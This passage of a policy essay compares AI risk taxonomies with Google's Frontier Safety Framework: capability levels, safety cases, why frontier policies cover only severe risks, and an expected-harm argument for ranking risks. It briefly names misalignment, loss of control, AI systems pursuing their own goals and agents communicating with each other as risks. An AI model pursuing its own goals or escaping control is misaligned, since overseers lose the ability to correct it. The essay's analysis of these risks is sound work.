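The framework sets *critical capability levels*, the points at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless Google protects against it. One is the ability to do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. Version 3.1 added lower *tracked* levels for harm that is "significant but not severe". Google tests a new model before its first outside release. If the model is close to a critical level, Google plans a response, usually stronger safeguards. If the model has reached the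 level, Google must also write a *safety case*, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body then decides whether to release the model.

The table shows how fully each list covers the six areas and the repository's seventh domain. "Must consider" means a company has to think about the risk but may decide it isn't systemic.

| Area | Shelby and colleagues | *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* | NIST | EU safety chapter | Google |
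|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Yes | Partly | Yes | Must consider | No |
| Information hazards | Mainly privacy | Yes | Yes | Must consider | No |
| Misinformation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Must consider | No |
| Malicious uses | Partly | Yes | Yes | Weapons, hacking and manipulation required | Severe cases only |
| Human-computer interaction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Large-scale manipulation required | Large-scale manipulation |
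| Environment and economy | Yes | Yes | Environment and copying of creative work | Must consider | No |
| Failures of AI systems | No | Yes | Partly | Loss of control required | Misalignment and automated AI research |

### Why the strongest models get the shortest lists

A company can find out before release whether a model can explain how to make a nerve agent, but not whether it will make hiring less fair, because that depends on which employers use it and how. Google defines its levels by what a model is able to do, so harms that depend on where and how a model is used are hard to fit in. When DeepMind researchers proposed their three layers of testing in 2023, they warned that tests of capability alone would miss such harms.

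Severe risks are also the ones that stronger models are most likely to add. A small, old model can insult people or invent a voting deadline, so a rule that applied only to the strongest models would leave most of these harms unaddressed. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* that future models might bring risks "beyond those posed by present-day models". Weidinger and colleagues had considered only current models and similar ones, so the framework begins roughly with the risks outside their taxonomy's scope.

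Google recommends "exceptional security" for a model that could automate its researchers' work, even if this slows innovation considerably. Few people would accept such a slowdown to prevent rude replies. Other laws also deal with some of the ordinary harms, such as the EU's data protection law and the AI Act's separate rules for software that sorts job applications.

These are good reasons for a short list, but companies also benefit from one. A company can make a promise about a capability its model doesn't yet have without changing much today, while a promise to end biased answers would apply to every product it already sells. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers that had written and published their own policies, all about severe risks. Anthropic (2023) describes its policy as a way of addressing "catastrophic risks".

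Google says its other practices deal with the risks outside the framework, but this is less reassuring because it publishes less about them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) follows the framework closely and includes about 15 pages on manipulation alone. By contrast, Reuel and colleagues found in 2025 that developers' reports on bias and environmental effects were sparse and getting sparser. The short lists may not have caused this, but they make it easier to overlook, because a company can follow its framework exactly and still publish nothing about either subject.

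Google says it begins by considering a wide range of risks, drawn from sources that include its "internal risk taxonomies." It then narrows this list to the areas where severe harm seems most likely. Later testing, however careful, will not add a risk that the initial list left out.

### A list without a ranking

The DeepMind taxonomy does not rank harms, so a model's sexist story seems to matter as much as its help with a cyber attack. *The AI risk repository* has the same problem on a larger scale, because it does not record how likely or severe its 1,725 risks are, or how they affect one another. It calls for further work to estimate these. The number of documents that mention a risk cannot replace such estimates. For example, only 7% of the documents discuss AI systems interacting with each other, although about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents communicated during the Hugging Face incident.

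In defence of Weidinger and colleagues, they were trying to make sure that developers didn't miss anything, and a ranking would have required numbers that nobody had. The usual way to compare risks is by *expected harm*:

expected harm = probability × severity

Suppose a company can prevent only one of two harms (the numbers are invented). Biased answers are certain to reach 2 million people and do 1 point of harm to each, for a total of 2 million points. Help with a biological weapon would do 10 billion points of harm, but only if it led to an attack. The expected harms are equal if the chance of an attack is 1 in 5,000. If some experts put the chance at 1 in 500 and others at 1 in 50,000, the expected harm from the weapon is 20 million points by the first estimate, ten times the harm from bias, and 200,000 points by the second, a tenth of it.

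In 2021 DeepMind's researchers would have had even less evidence for ranking the risks. If they had ranked them by the strength of the evidence, the gender of voice assistants would have come above malicious code. That ranking would have been a poor guide by late 2025, when hackers were using Claude to run most of a cyberattack. Leaving the list unranked at least avoided playing down malicious code.

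This defence works less well for the taxonomy's coverage, which left out systems that pursue their own goals. It also doesn't explain why the authors left out severity. They didn't need a probability to say whether a harm could kill people, how many it might affect, or whether anyone could undo it. If a model insults someone, the company can apologise and retrain it, but it can't take back a phone number the model has given to a stalker. A severity column would have been rough, but it would have helped readers decide which harms to address first.

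Google has since shown that a rough ranking is possible by dividing harm into significant and severe, although it admits that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Google DeepMind (2025) said the framework was designed to treat risks in proportion to their severity. But Google's ranking suits a company that trains the strongest models. A hospital that buys a chatbot would worry far more about wrong doses than about automated AI research, and a bank would be more concerned about fraud and unfair lending. Each could start from the same unranked list and order it differently.
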